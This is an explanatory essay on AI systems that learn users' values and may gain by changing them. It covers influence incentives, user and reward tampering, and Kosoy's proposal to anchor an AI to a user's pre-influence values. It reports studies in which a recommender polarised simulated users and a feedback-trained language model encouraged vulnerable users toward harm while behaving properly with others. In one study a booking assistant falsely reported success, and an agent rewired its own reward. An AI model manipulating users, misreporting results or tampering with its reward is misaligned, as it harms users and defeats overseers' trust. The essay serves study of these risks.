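# Learning a user's values from the time before the AI could influence them

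## How an AI that learns what you want can gain by changing it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Nobody can write down everything they want in a form a machine could follow, so most methods have the system learn it from evidence, such as the options a person picks, the answers they rate highly, and the corrections they make. The system then acts to satisfy the wants it has inferred. These methods usually treat a person's wants as fixed, so that the system can be right or wrong about them but does not change them.

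What people want changes partly because of what they read, watch and talk to, including any AI system they consult every day. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most readers will welcome that change. But if an AI's score depends on how satisfied its user is, it can raise the score either by giving the user what they want or by making the user easier to please.

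Researchers mostly discuss this using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying things and receiving scores. A *policy* is a complete rule for what the system does in each situation. A *reward function* gives a number to each step, and training pushes the system towards the policy that earns the largest total. A *utility function* gives one number to a whole history, from the first step to the last. The *target* is the set of values that determines these numbers. This last term is useful mainly when the person can change, because there is then more than one candidate for the target, and the candidates may conflict.

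### A model in which the person can change

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and one reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each possible "cognitive state" θ of the person. θ includes everything about the person that affects how they would rate an event. The transition rule now gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next θ, given the current state, the current θ and the AI's action. An action can therefore change the world, the person, or both, and a person can rate an event highly today but rate the same event very low next month.

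"Change of values" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary speech. In the model, a person's reward function counts as changed if the best available technique for learning it would give a different output later than it does today. Hunger or a false belief could produce such a difference. Carroll and colleagues accept this on the grounds that nobody knows how to separate a person's values cleanly from their moods, biases and beliefs.

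Influence has to be measured against a baseline, because the person would have changed somewhat anyway. The model's baseline is how θ would develop under an *inaction policy*, in which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it makes any course of development more or less likely than it would have been under inaction. An *influence incentive* exists when every policy that achieves the best score influences the person, which means the AI scores higher by changing the user's values than by leaving them to develop without it. The definition covers both good and bad changes, and a therapy chatbot or a tutor may exist to bring about a change. Doing nothing is also an idealisation, since some systems, such as a news feed, have to show something.

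### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The paper's central example has one user, Bob, and an AI that chooses between two actions at each step. It can show Bob conspiracy videos, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist or keep him one, or it can do nothing, after which he returns to his original outlook. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows the videos |
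|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original values | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Each version of Bob has preferences about what he should be shown if he becomes the other. The original Bob does not want to be shown the videos even if he comes to believe them, while the converted Bob wants to be shown them even if he stops believing them.

Now let each step take its score from the values Bob holds at that step. The first showing meets the original Bob and earns −100. Every later showing meets a believer and earns +100. Over *H* steps, showing the videos throughout earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing throughout earns 10*H*:

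- over one step, −100 against 10;
- over two steps, 0 against 20;
- over three steps, 100 against 30;
- over ten steps, 800 against 100.

So when the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the AI adds up its score, is greater than two, the best policy is to convert Bob immediately and keep him converted.

If the target is instead the original Bob's score for all ten steps, the videos earn −1,000 and inaction earns +100. If the converted Bob scores all ten, the videos earn +1,000 and inaction earns −1,000. No policy is best under both sets of values, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

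One could object that the numbers were chosen to produce the incentive. If conversion is so bad for Bob, he should have scored the first showing at −10,000, and the incentive would disappear at any ordinary horizon. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets the original Bob set his score so as to override his later self. The converted Bob may then raise his own score in return, and the two could go on like this without end. They add that summing the scores rests on two contested assumptions: that a person's good adds up over time, and that a point awarded by Bob today is worth the same as a point awarded by a changed Bob tomorrow. The reply seems right, but it leaves the example as a proof only that the incentive *can* arise. How often it arises among real people depends on quantities nobody has measured.

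The pattern is fairly general. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about deterministic cases with two possible sets of values and an irreversible change. Suppose the long-run average score per step after the change is higher, by some fixed margin, than the best average possible without it. Then, for a long enough horizon, scoring each moment by the person's values at that moment creates an influence incentive. As with Bob, the AI loses score only once, when it changes the person, and gains at every step afterwards.

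A short planning horizon helps with Bob but not with clickbait. A misleading headline wins a click immediately, while the reader's loss of trust in the recommendations only appears later. A system that looks only one step ahead will therefore choose the clickbait, which a longer horizon may prevent. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

### Why no malice is needed

The arithmetic about Bob doesn't assume that the AI wants to deceive or convert anyone. Training favours whatever sequence of actions earns the most reward, and Bob's mind is part of the environment that those actions can change. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a standard learning algorithm would find a sequence that works by changing the user, without being prompted to. Their simulated recommender offered a user 30 political articles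 in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user had a set probability of clicking on each kind. The "strong left" user, for instance, had a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, and so more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

With the left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying what kind of user it had. During the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked far more readily. It exploited the same effect with every user except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans had built this polarising effect into their simulated users, based on some studies of social media, so the experiment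 is no evidence about how real readers respond. It does show that ordinary trial and error can find a way to gain by changing a user's opinions, where one exists.

Language models show something similar. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model in a therapy setting was encouraging users who felt drawn to drug use, theft or violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers attribute the behaviour to imperfect feedback, not to a hostile designer. When they let the models reason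 in private, they found some apparent strategising, but mostly warped reasoning that justified whatever training had rewarded.

Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive does not depend on intent, and it also covers influence that earns the system no reward. Suppose a designer rewards a system only for acting at random, and random behaviour happens to change what users care about. An influence incentive still exists under this definition, because every best-scoring policy causes the change. Earlier definitions would have excluded it as an accidental side effect. The broader definition seems better suited to a user who cares more about whether the AI will change them than about why.

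It is less clear how strongly training pushes commercial assistants in this direction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current methods of training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a standard preference model, which stands in for human judgement by scoring an assistant's replies during training. Users' raw ratings suggested that they favoured replies with the potential to disempower them. But selecting replies more strictly by the preference model's score did not much change the share of such replies, so the model neither amplified the problem nor removed it. The paper cautions that ratings of satisfaction in the moment may miss effects that take longer to appear.

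### Tampering with the report and changing the wish

A related but different problem arises when the AI corrupts the information about what the user wants without changing the user. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's software starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. A visit to the user corrects the setting, but the grid also has tiles that let the agent change the settings itself. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will switch on rewards for both rocks and diamonds, and then gather both. This changes the software's record of what the user wants, while the user still wants diamonds.

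An agent can also leave the record alone and misrepresent the facts behind a judgement. Williams and colleagues found that a booking assistant learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed. It received a thumbs-up, although the users still wanted a ticket and did not have one.

In Bob's case, by contrast, the AI learns his values correctly at every step, and when the converted Bob asks for more videos, he really wants them. Making the channel between Bob and the AI tamper-proof would not weaken the AI's incentive to convert him.

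A remedy for one problem therefore may not work for the other. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent cannot change the user's intended reward. One of their designs treats that reward as a hidden fact, so the agent gains by learning about it and has nothing to gain by corrupting the evidence. This works only if the agent cannot change the fact, but a recommender can change a user's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans, who call the second problem *user tampering*, find one remedy that might transfer, which is to score recommendations by a model of the user's tastes instead of the user's clicks. But they point out that someone may develop an interest in politics on their own, and a system that kept using an outdated model of them would serve them badly. The model has to follow that change while ignoring an interest that the recommender created.

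It is also harder to separate a wish from the report of it in people than on a grid. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of psychology and economics suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked, in response to how the question is put. Patients judge a treatment more favourably when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, although the odds are identical. If asking can shape the answer, an AI that learns what people want will have some effect on what they want just by asking.

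### Whose evaluation should count

Measuring a user's wishes more accurately cannot settle what an AI should do when those wishes change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Both requests are sincere. Suppose the assistant had been soothing her worries about her health all along, because she gave better ratings when she was calmer. Alice is now truly content, but her earlier self would be horrified.

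A general formula can't decide such cases from the scores alone either. Carroll and colleagues describe a second user, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She scores a nudge at −100 when tired and +100 when energised, and when energised she would want the nudges even for times when she is tired. These scores all match Bob's. Many people will side with Bob as he was before the videos and with Diana as she is after the workout, but a rule that uses only the scores can't do both. Carroll and colleagues compare eight formal rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be much use.

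Most of the disagreement is between three answers. An *anchored target* scores everything the AI does by the values the user held before the AI began to influence them. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has worked out the fullest proposal of this kind. A *current-value target* scores what happens at each moment by the values the user holds then, which is the rule that led to Bob's conversion. A *counterfactual target* uses the values the user would have come to hold without the AI, or after ideal reflection. If Alice already wanted to be held to her diet before her first request, an anchored target set at that point rules out fast food. A current-value target favours placing the order. Under a counterfactual target, the answer depends on whether she would have stopped worrying about her health if the assistant had never soothed her.

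## The case for fixing the user's values before the AI acts

Kosoy proposes an AI that works out what its user wanted before the AI could influence them, then pursues those goals more capably than the user could. Ratings and instructions do not affect the AI's score. The AI has to identify the user in its model of the world, infer the user's goals from their behavior, and determine when its own influence began. Kosoy called the first version (2022) Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), and the later one Physicalist Superimitation (PSI). Both build on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel of how an agent can reason about which computations the physical world is running.

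### Finding programs in the physical world

Most theories of learning agents split the world into the agent and everything else, and the agent's hypotheses are predictions of what it will observe next. Kosoy and Appel point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that this makes some absurd hypotheses look reasonable. If somebody throws a towel over the agent's camera, the agent has to take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black, because "every pixel is black" is a very simple event in terms of its own observations. Kosoy explained to Daniel Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that such an agent also cannot describe things that happened before it existed, so it could not even have beliefs about the user's earlier life.

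In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis describes the whole universe from the outside, including the AI. It covers the physical facts, the outputs of every possible program, and the connections between them. For example, when a calculator multiplies two numbers, the digits on its screen depend on the output of the multiplication program. The theory uses connections like this to define running a program. A universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

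Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, the AI does not know which, and nothing in the world except a lamp could depend on the output. If the lamp would be lit for 1 and dark for 0, the world is certainly running the program. If the lamp has an even chance of being lit whatever the output, there is no sign of the program. If the chance of a lit lamp is 0.9 for one output and 0.3 for the other, the difference is 0.6, and the AI should be at least 60 per cent sure that the world is running the program. Kosoy and Appel prove a bound of this form. It is only a lower bound because examining the world more closely could always reveal further traces of the program.

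The AI finds itself by applying the same test to its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it works out whether the world would differ, under that hypothesis, depending on which arm its program raises on seeing one. If so, the hypothesis implies that the world is running the AI's program with a red room as its input.

An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and it chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set. The AI needs the set to suppose that a program gave a particular output. It does this by keeping only the distributions under which the program gives that output and looking at what else is true under them.

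### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In this theory, a person is also a program that takes in experiences and outputs actions. But the world runs an enormous number of programs and few of them have goals, so the AI needs a way to tell which ones are agents and what those agents want.

Kosoy's test starts from how hard it would be to match the program by luck. Take a utility function *U*, draw policies at random, and find the share of them that do at least as well by *U* as the program's own policy does. If only one random policy in a trillion does as well, the program is very good at getting what *U* rewards. By itself this isn't enough, because every program is unbeatable at behaving exactly as it does. A utility function that rewards "do exactly what she did" fits any person perfectly and is useless as an account of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient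 to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem, which Kosoy disputes. Her rule penalises each utility function for its length:

weight of *U* ∝ 2^(−K(*U*)) ÷ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by *U* as the user's own policy)

Here K(*U*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *U*, the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates it. The weight halves with each extra bit and is inversely proportional to the chance that a random policy would do as well.

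For example, suppose a user called Ruth grows tomatoes in a greenhouse. All summer she waters, prunes and opens the vents according to the weather. Suppose also that describing her whole policy takes 200 bits, and that one random policy in 2⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, keeps the plants alive as well as hers does.

| Candidate goal | Bits to describe it | Share of random policies that do at least as well | Weight |
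|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the tomatoes alive | 20 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2³⁰ |
| Do exactly what Ruth does | 200 | 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| Let the tomatoes die | 20 | 1 | 2⁻²⁰ |

As a candidate for Ruth's goal, keeping the tomatoes alive is favored over copying Ruth by about a billion to one. Copying her is harder to do by luck, but a description of that goal must include her whole policy, which cancels the advantage. Letting the tomatoes die is as simple a goal as keeping them alive, but every policy achieves it at least as well as Ruth's does.

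Ruth does not have to be perfect. If she loses a few plants through carelessness, a larger share of random policies will match her behavior, perhaps one in 2⁴⁵. The weight of the simple goal then falls to 2²⁵, which still far outweighs the alternatives. An AI that adopted this goal would try to save the plants she lost, while an AI that copied her would lose them again.

The result depends heavily on how the AI draws its random policies. The table is for a draw that favours simpler policies, where a policy with a 200-bit description has a chance of about 2⁻²⁰⁰. If every sequence of actions were equally likely instead, and Ruth made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions over the summer, a random policy would match all of them with a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The weight of "do exactly what Ruth does" would then rise to 2⁸⁰⁰. Keeping the tomatoes alive could outweigh it only if fewer than one random policy in 2⁸²⁰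 did as well as hers, which is unlikely when many of her decisions make no difference to the plants. The proposal therefore seems to need a draw that favours simple policies, which Kosoy and Appel do suggest.

The same numbers measure how much of an agent a program is. Ruth's tomato-growing scores 30 bits, which is 50 for difficulty minus 20 for the length of the goal. If no utility function gives a program a large positive score, the program is not much of an agent. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) replaces this score with a related measure, which she interprets as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

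### From PreDCA to PSI

PreDCA begins by identifying the AI's *precursors*, which are the agents that could have followed some policy under which the AI's source code would never have run. These include the person who switched the AI on, a cat that could have chewed through the power cable, and any distant aliens who could have invaded Earth beforehand.

The definition's test gives no usable answer for a hypothesis in which Ruth is certain to build the AI, because supposing that she doesn't build it contradicts the hypothesis. To fix this, Kosoy suggested running the test on slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave open whether the AI comes to exist. She also listed possible gaps in this definition among her main concerns about PreDCA.

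An AI that served whichever agent was nearest could build a new agent with easily satisfied goals and serve that instead. Requiring the user to be a precursor rules this out, because an agent that exists only because of the AI's actions could not have prevented the AI from existing. Kosoy applies the same reasoning to people the AI has modified, so only the person from before the modification counts as a precursor. To tell the user apart from other precursors, Kosoy looks for the agent in the tightest causal loop with the AI, such as a person in the same room who reads everything it prints and is in view of its camera.

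The "classification" in PreDCA was a defence against powerful agents in other possible universes. Such an agent might simulate the AI's surroundings, and the AI might come to believe it was living in the simulation. It could then take the simulator for a precursor and serve the simulator's goals. PreDCA was supposed to sort precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant, discard every hypothesis that contained a malign one, and combine the utility functions of the humans who remained. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier.

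PSI relies instead on the conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar starting assumptions and most of their evidence in common, will come to similar beliefs. The reasoning is that a simulation good enough to fool the AI would have to include the user, because the AI observes the user closely. The user would then have as much reason as the AI to believe in the simulation. If that is right, the AI should not end up with a view of the world that the user would reject on the same evidence. Kosoy states the conjecture informally, and it covers human users only if humans count as physicalist agents, which she leaves open.

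Once the AI has found the user, it performs "superimitation", which means taking in another agent's policy and producing behaviour that pursues the same goals significantly better. Most research on inferring goals from behaviour aims at something that does about as well as the original agent, or does better only by making fewer random errors. Kosoy acknowledges that the AI can infer a utility function exactly only from a perfect agent, which leaves nothing to improve. With an imperfect agent, errors in the inference might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing the goal more skilfully. The AI therefore needs some definite advantage over the user. Better sensors and more ways to act would help, but Kosoy finds that disappointing as an account of superhuman ability. She prefers to give the AI faster computing, including the ability to run computations that the user can't run at all.

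In the full PSI procedure, the AI identifies all the agents in each hypothesis about the universe and picks out the user, discarding the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one. It then infers the user's utility function. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, scoring each one by the utility function of the user in it. A more elaborate version also infers the user's prior beliefs and has the possible users bargain with each other. The procedure specifies what the AI should optimise, but not how a real computer could do it. Kosoy hopes that some practical algorithm can approximate it, as learning algorithms in simpler settings approximate ideal reasoning without tracking every hypothesis.

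### Where the user's past ends

The AI still has to know where on the user's timeline to stop. In this theory, one agent affects another if a different action by the first would change what the second observes. Kosoy's notes on PreDCA describe a way to measure this effect: suppose the AI acted at random at some moment, and calculate how much the user's observations in a given interval would reveal about what it did, a quantity called mutual information. As long as the mutual information is zero for everything the AI might do, the AI has had no influence on the user. The *anchor point* is the last moment on the user's timeline before the AI has any influence.

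Suppose somebody switches the AI on at nine o'clock, but nothing it does affects Ruth until she reads its first message at ten. The anchor point is then just before ten, and the anchored target is Ruth's utility function at that moment. If her values change between nine and ten for reasons unrelated to the AI, the target includes those changes.

Ruth's past contains only the situations that happened to come up, and the AI may have to act in situations nobody had thought of. Kosoy's answer is that the user is a program, and a program determines an output for every input, including inputs it never received. For example, the record of a chess program's games covers a few thousand positions, but the program would produce a move in any position. The AI can therefore, in principle, consult the user's entire policy as it stood at the anchor point. It could work out what Ruth, as she was just before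 ten, would do if she inherited a farm five years later.

Many different programs would fit the same recorded behaviour, so the AI needs a way to choose between them. Kosoy suggests that it should probably favour the simpler ones. The AI can also keep collecting evidence after the anchor point. Old letters, neuroscience and conversations with the living Ruth might all improve its estimate of what she was like just before ten. New evidence would change the estimate, but the AI would still be estimating what she was like at that time. The evidence doesn't have to be limited to outward behaviour. Kosoy speculates that a mature version of the theory would also treat parts of a person's inner mental life as inputs and outputs.

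In Kosoy's proposal, the AI therefore serves the user as a program fixed at the anchor point. After that point, the user reads the AI's messages and may come to want different things, but their later actions do not affect the AI's utility function.

Using a whole policy also helps with moods like Diana's. Carroll and colleagues give her a different reward function when she is tired, but tiredness can also be an input to a program that stays the same. Diana's policy covers what she does both when tired and when energised, and the AI has to find one utility function that best explains both. It doesn't have to treat her mood at the anchor point as her settled view.

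Choosing a date doesn't by itself separate Bob's values from his vulnerabilities. His policy before he sees any conspiracy videos already includes what he would do after watching a hundred of them, which is to ask for more. The AI has to decide whether that response is evidence of his goals or a mistake that the videos would lead him into. Whatever it decides, the response is a fact about the earlier Bob, so showing him videos does not alter it.

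### Why changing the user does not change the score

Kosoy puts the main argument in a sentence: if the AI imitates only the user's past, there is "no perverse incentive to modify the user". Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. The AI ranks its policies only by how much utility it expects from them, as measured by the target.
2. The target is the utility function of the user as they were at the anchor point.
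3. The anchor point comes before the AI has any influence on the user, so nothing the AI does can affect what the user was like then.
4. Therefore nothing the AI does can change the target.
5. Therefore the AI cannot raise its score by replacing the user's values with values that are easier to satisfy.

A longer planning horizon made converting Bob worthwhile for the AI when the target was his current values. But with an anchored target, the scores he would give as a believer never count, and each further step of videos puts the AI another 110 points below what it would score by doing nothing. Planning further ahead therefore only makes converting him look worse.

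Everitt and colleagues had to assume for their hidden-reward design that the agent cannot change what the user wants. Fixing the user's values before the AI acts also satisfies this assumption, because an AI may be able to change what a user wants now, but not what the user wanted last year.

The argument doesn't depend on defining manipulation or detecting an intention to manipulate. It also doesn't weaken as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable AI will know more ways of changing people's minds but will be no more able to affect the past. Kosoy considers it another advantage of PSI that the AI works directly towards goals in the world, with no limits on its knowledge, its methods or the size of its effects. Approaches that restrict an AI so that it can't do much to people also make it less useful, which PSI would not have to do.

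The argument rules out changing the user as a way of changing the target, but the AI may still change the user for other reasons. If the past user's utility function favours some change in the present user, perhaps because it would help bring about something else the past user wanted, the AI has a reason to make that change. The argument also assumes that the AI optimises the target and has identified the right person and moment.

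None of the five steps relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, so they would apply equally to a much cruder system, such as one that had a person fill in a long questionnaire about their values before first using it and never updated the answers. That system would make many mistakes about what the person wanted, but it would gain nothing by changing the person's mind afterwards. The physicalist theory is supposed to add a target good enough to give to a very powerful system.

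Kosoy also argues that a user should want an AI like this. A user choosing which AI to switch on can judge the options only by their current values and beliefs, so the rational choice is the AI that does best by their utility function according to those beliefs. To the objection that an AI could have more accurate beliefs than the user's, Kosoy replies that it can start from the user's beliefs and still end up better informed, because it will see more evidence. This is a strong argument about the moment of choice, but it does not show that the user will have any reason to accept the arrangement twenty years later, and the AI's target would stay the same even if the user then disagreed with it. Kosoy does not regard lock-in as a serious concern, and she accepts that the AI would defer to the living user only as far as the inferred values required.

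Another objection is that people do not have utility functions, in which case the second step refers to something that doesn't exist. Kosoy thinks this is confused, because asking whether an AI is good or safe already assumes that people have reasonably well-defined values by which to judge it. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. If a person is more like several agents, or a series of agents with different preferences at different times, she suggests that these might cooperate well enough to behave as one, and that otherwise the theory will need extending. The comparison with the sun works only if the vagueness is too small to affect the decisions that depend on it. Astronomers can check this for the sun, but nobody has yet done so for human values,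 and Kosoy herself says that philosophical argument alone won't settle the matter.

### How much of this exists

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents PSI as an informal idea, the first stage on a route to a toy model with unrealistic assumptions, then a more realistic model, and finally a working system. Most of the work on PSI has to wait for a general mathematical theory of agents, which is unfinished. Kosoy says the case for developing such a theory is much more robust than the case for PSI. PSI as described also serves a single user, and she leaves it to others to extend it to groups.

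One gap is that the theory limits what an AI built on it could value. In the original form of infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can never count it as bad that the world runs one more computation. A purely selfish agent must therefore treat death as the worst possible outcome. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can apparently imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. If a user thought it terrible for the world to contain certain kinds of suffering, PSI might have to ignore that part of their values. Kosoy thought the practical difference might be small, since the AI would have little reason to run such computations anyway. Around the start of 2025, she wrote that this had been by far the biggest problem with the framework, and therefore with PSI, and that she now had a proposed solution.

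Kosoy's more recent writing treats PSI as a possible approach but not as the main task. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding appeal that was online in March 2026, calls PSI "one candidate approach" to a protocol for aligning AI. It lists the current priorities of her two-person research group with Appel as learning theory, agents that reason about their own computations, and interactions between several agents. An undated note in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* gives her reason for keeping the idea. She believes a full superintelligence would be easier to align than a narrow, restricted AI, contrary to what many researchers expect, because a full superintelligence could use PSI "or something in that vein".

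## The case for following the user's values as they change

Those who think an AI should follow the user's current values object that if it is tied to the values the user held before it could influence them, the user has no way to give it new aims. In their view, the AI is there to serve the user as they are now.

Alice is a hard case for this view because she tried to settle the matter in advance, when health problems led her to ask for the diet. In one version of the case, she spends a year thinking it over on her own, without the assistant soothing her worries, and decides that she would rather enjoy her meals than live as long as possible. She then asks for fast food. If her earlier values put health first, an assistant anchored to them will keep refusing.

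The earlier Alice wanted the diet for the sake of her health. If her doctor had told her that the illness was gone, an assistant serving the earlier Alice would also drop the diet once it knew the diet no longer helped. An assistant following her current values would act differently from one following her earlier values only when what she wants for its own sake has changed.

### The right to change one's mind

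The simplest argument for following the present Alice's values is that she has to live with the result. Carroll and colleagues say this is why people find a current-value target attractive, and they illustrate it with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A user, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he will dislike the life. Judged entirely by his initial values, the best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him forever, even though he loses 10 points at every step by his new values. Carroll and colleagues note that this loss can be made arbitrarily large.

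Derek knew the risk and accepted it, but he did so on behalf of a later self who doesn't agree. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses a philosopher choosing between a teaching job in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden. It argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. This is a clearer objection to a counterfactual target than to an anchored one, because Derek did hold his old ambition during the life in question, only at an earlier stage.

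The argument from autonomy doesn't depend on what is good for Alice. Parfit points out that we may think it wrong to override someone's present desires even when doing so would be best for them. A friend of Alice's can believe that the diet is better for her and still have no right to padlock her fridge. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, observes that letting people revise their wills, divorce, and withdraw consent makes sense partly because we accept that values can really change. The law does hold people to some earlier commitments, such as debts, but a debt is owed to somebody else, while Alice made her promise to herself.

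How much this matters depends on what the AI controls. If Alice's assistant refuses, she can ring the restaurant herself. Kosoy has in mind a superintelligent AI, which might leave her no such alternative if it pursued the goals she had twenty years ago.

### What a lapsed desire can still claim

An anchored target makes sense only if Alice's earlier wishes still matter to some degree after she has stopped having them. Parfit's discussion of past desires is the usual starting point.

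Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want this only if I still feel like swimming then, so once the desire is gone, nobody has a reason to satisfy it. Parfit thinks many of the desires we expect to enjoy satisfying are like this. An AI with an anchored target could easily handle them, because the condition was part of the user's original desire.

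Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice from destruction and paying regularly into a fund for it. He wants Venice saved even if he later stops caring. Then he develops a new passion and does stop caring. If his desires count equally whenever in his life he has them, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, his fifty years of caring may outweigh the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, although he has no wish to continue and never will again.

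Parfit considers two ways of losing a desire like this. In the first, the person changes their mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit finds it plausible that they can then ignore the old desire, because it rested on a judgement they now reject. He makes an exception for changes the person regards as corruption, because someone who thinks their ideals have decayed still believes what they used to believe, even if they care about it less.

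In the second case, the desire fades. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later came to prefer something else. He never decided that poetry mattered less. If past and present desires counted equally, he would have a strong reason to write poems now, even though he has no desire to, and he says most of us would find that hard to believe. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, takes Parfit's thesis to be that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and doubts that he has made the case for it. The argument depends heavily on our reaction to one example, and that reaction might be weaker if the young Parfit had wanted to finish a particular poem for his mother.

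Parfit's argument also supports the current-value target less than it first appears to. He is arguing against the theory that a rational person should give equal weight to all their desires, present and future. If past desires can be ignored because I don't have them now, he asks, why must I give weight to future desires, which I don't have now either? He borrows an example from Thomas Nagel of a young man who loves risk and spontaneity but expects to care about security and status in twenty years. If the young man thinks those future values worthless, Parfit says, he cannot rationally give them the same weight as his present ones. But an AI with a current-value target, as Carroll and colleagues define it, does give them that weight, because when it plans ahead it scores the twentieth year by the values he will hold then, whatever he thinks of them today. Parfit defends giving priority to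 the values a person holds when they decide, and those values may include many preferences about later years.

There are also positions between ignoring past selves and obeying them. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that someone facing a big decision that will change their values should aggregate the utilities of their different selves, which can include giving earlier selves some weight. One reason to give them weight is that they often made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Suppose Alice spent ten years of evenings and weekends building up savings to open a clinic, then lost interest just as she had enough. She could reasonably feel that she owed something to the earlier self who gave up that time.

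Someone who thinks the AI should follow Alice's current values can accept that she owes something to her earlier self. If she feels this obligation, it is among her current values and the AI will take it into account. If she doesn't feel it, perhaps she ought to, but it doesn't follow that her AI should enforce it on her earlier self's behalf. Friends who think we owe something to our past usually tell us so and leave the decision to us.

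### The Anchoring Problem

Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, asks which values an AI adviser should follow if its purpose is to help someone live better by their own standards. He calls this the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever values or ideal self the user has now.

Lang's imagined adviser keeps two models, one of the user as they are and one of the person they want to become, and gives whatever advice it expects to narrow the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian who has been trying to give up meat again is staying with a generous host, who offers her a meat dish. She asks the adviser whether to eat it. The adviser reminds her of her ideal, and she answers that this isn't who she is. There are three possible explanations:

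- the adviser's models were wrong about her;
- the models were right, but her values have since changed;
- the models are still right, and she is disowning values she still holds, through self-ignorance or weakness of will.

If she is honest and knows herself well, what she says will usually distinguish the first two explanations. "I never believed that" suggests the model was wrong, and "I no longer believe that" suggests her values changed. The third is harder to identify, because someone making excuses will use the same words. Finding a moral view painfully demanding may give a person a real reason to reject it, or may only make them want to.

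Lang rejects both always holding to the user's earlier values, which would miss real changes, and always following her latest ones, which would indulge every lapse. He proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user each have to give reasons. The adviser might ask the vegetarian what has changed, what she felt when she heard the advice, and whether she has met demands like this before. By default, the adviser should support the outlook she endorses when she deliberates, but it should be open to challenge, because an impulse she doesn't yet endorse may be the beginning of a better view. Lang's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing he is doing wrong.

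The user only has to show that her new values are now hers, not that they are good. If a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated, the adviser can ask her to explain it more fully. It cannot veto her decision, but it may decline to update its models until she has given it enough reason to, and it waits if the evidence is inconclusive.

This is much better than treating the latest request as the user's values. A defender of the current-value target can then say that Alice's assistant should ask her about the fast food before ordering it, and should take her old request as a sign that she may regret the order. If she has thought it through, the assistant should follow her present view. Diana, tired on her couch, may also agree, if she thinks for a moment, that she still wants to be nudged.

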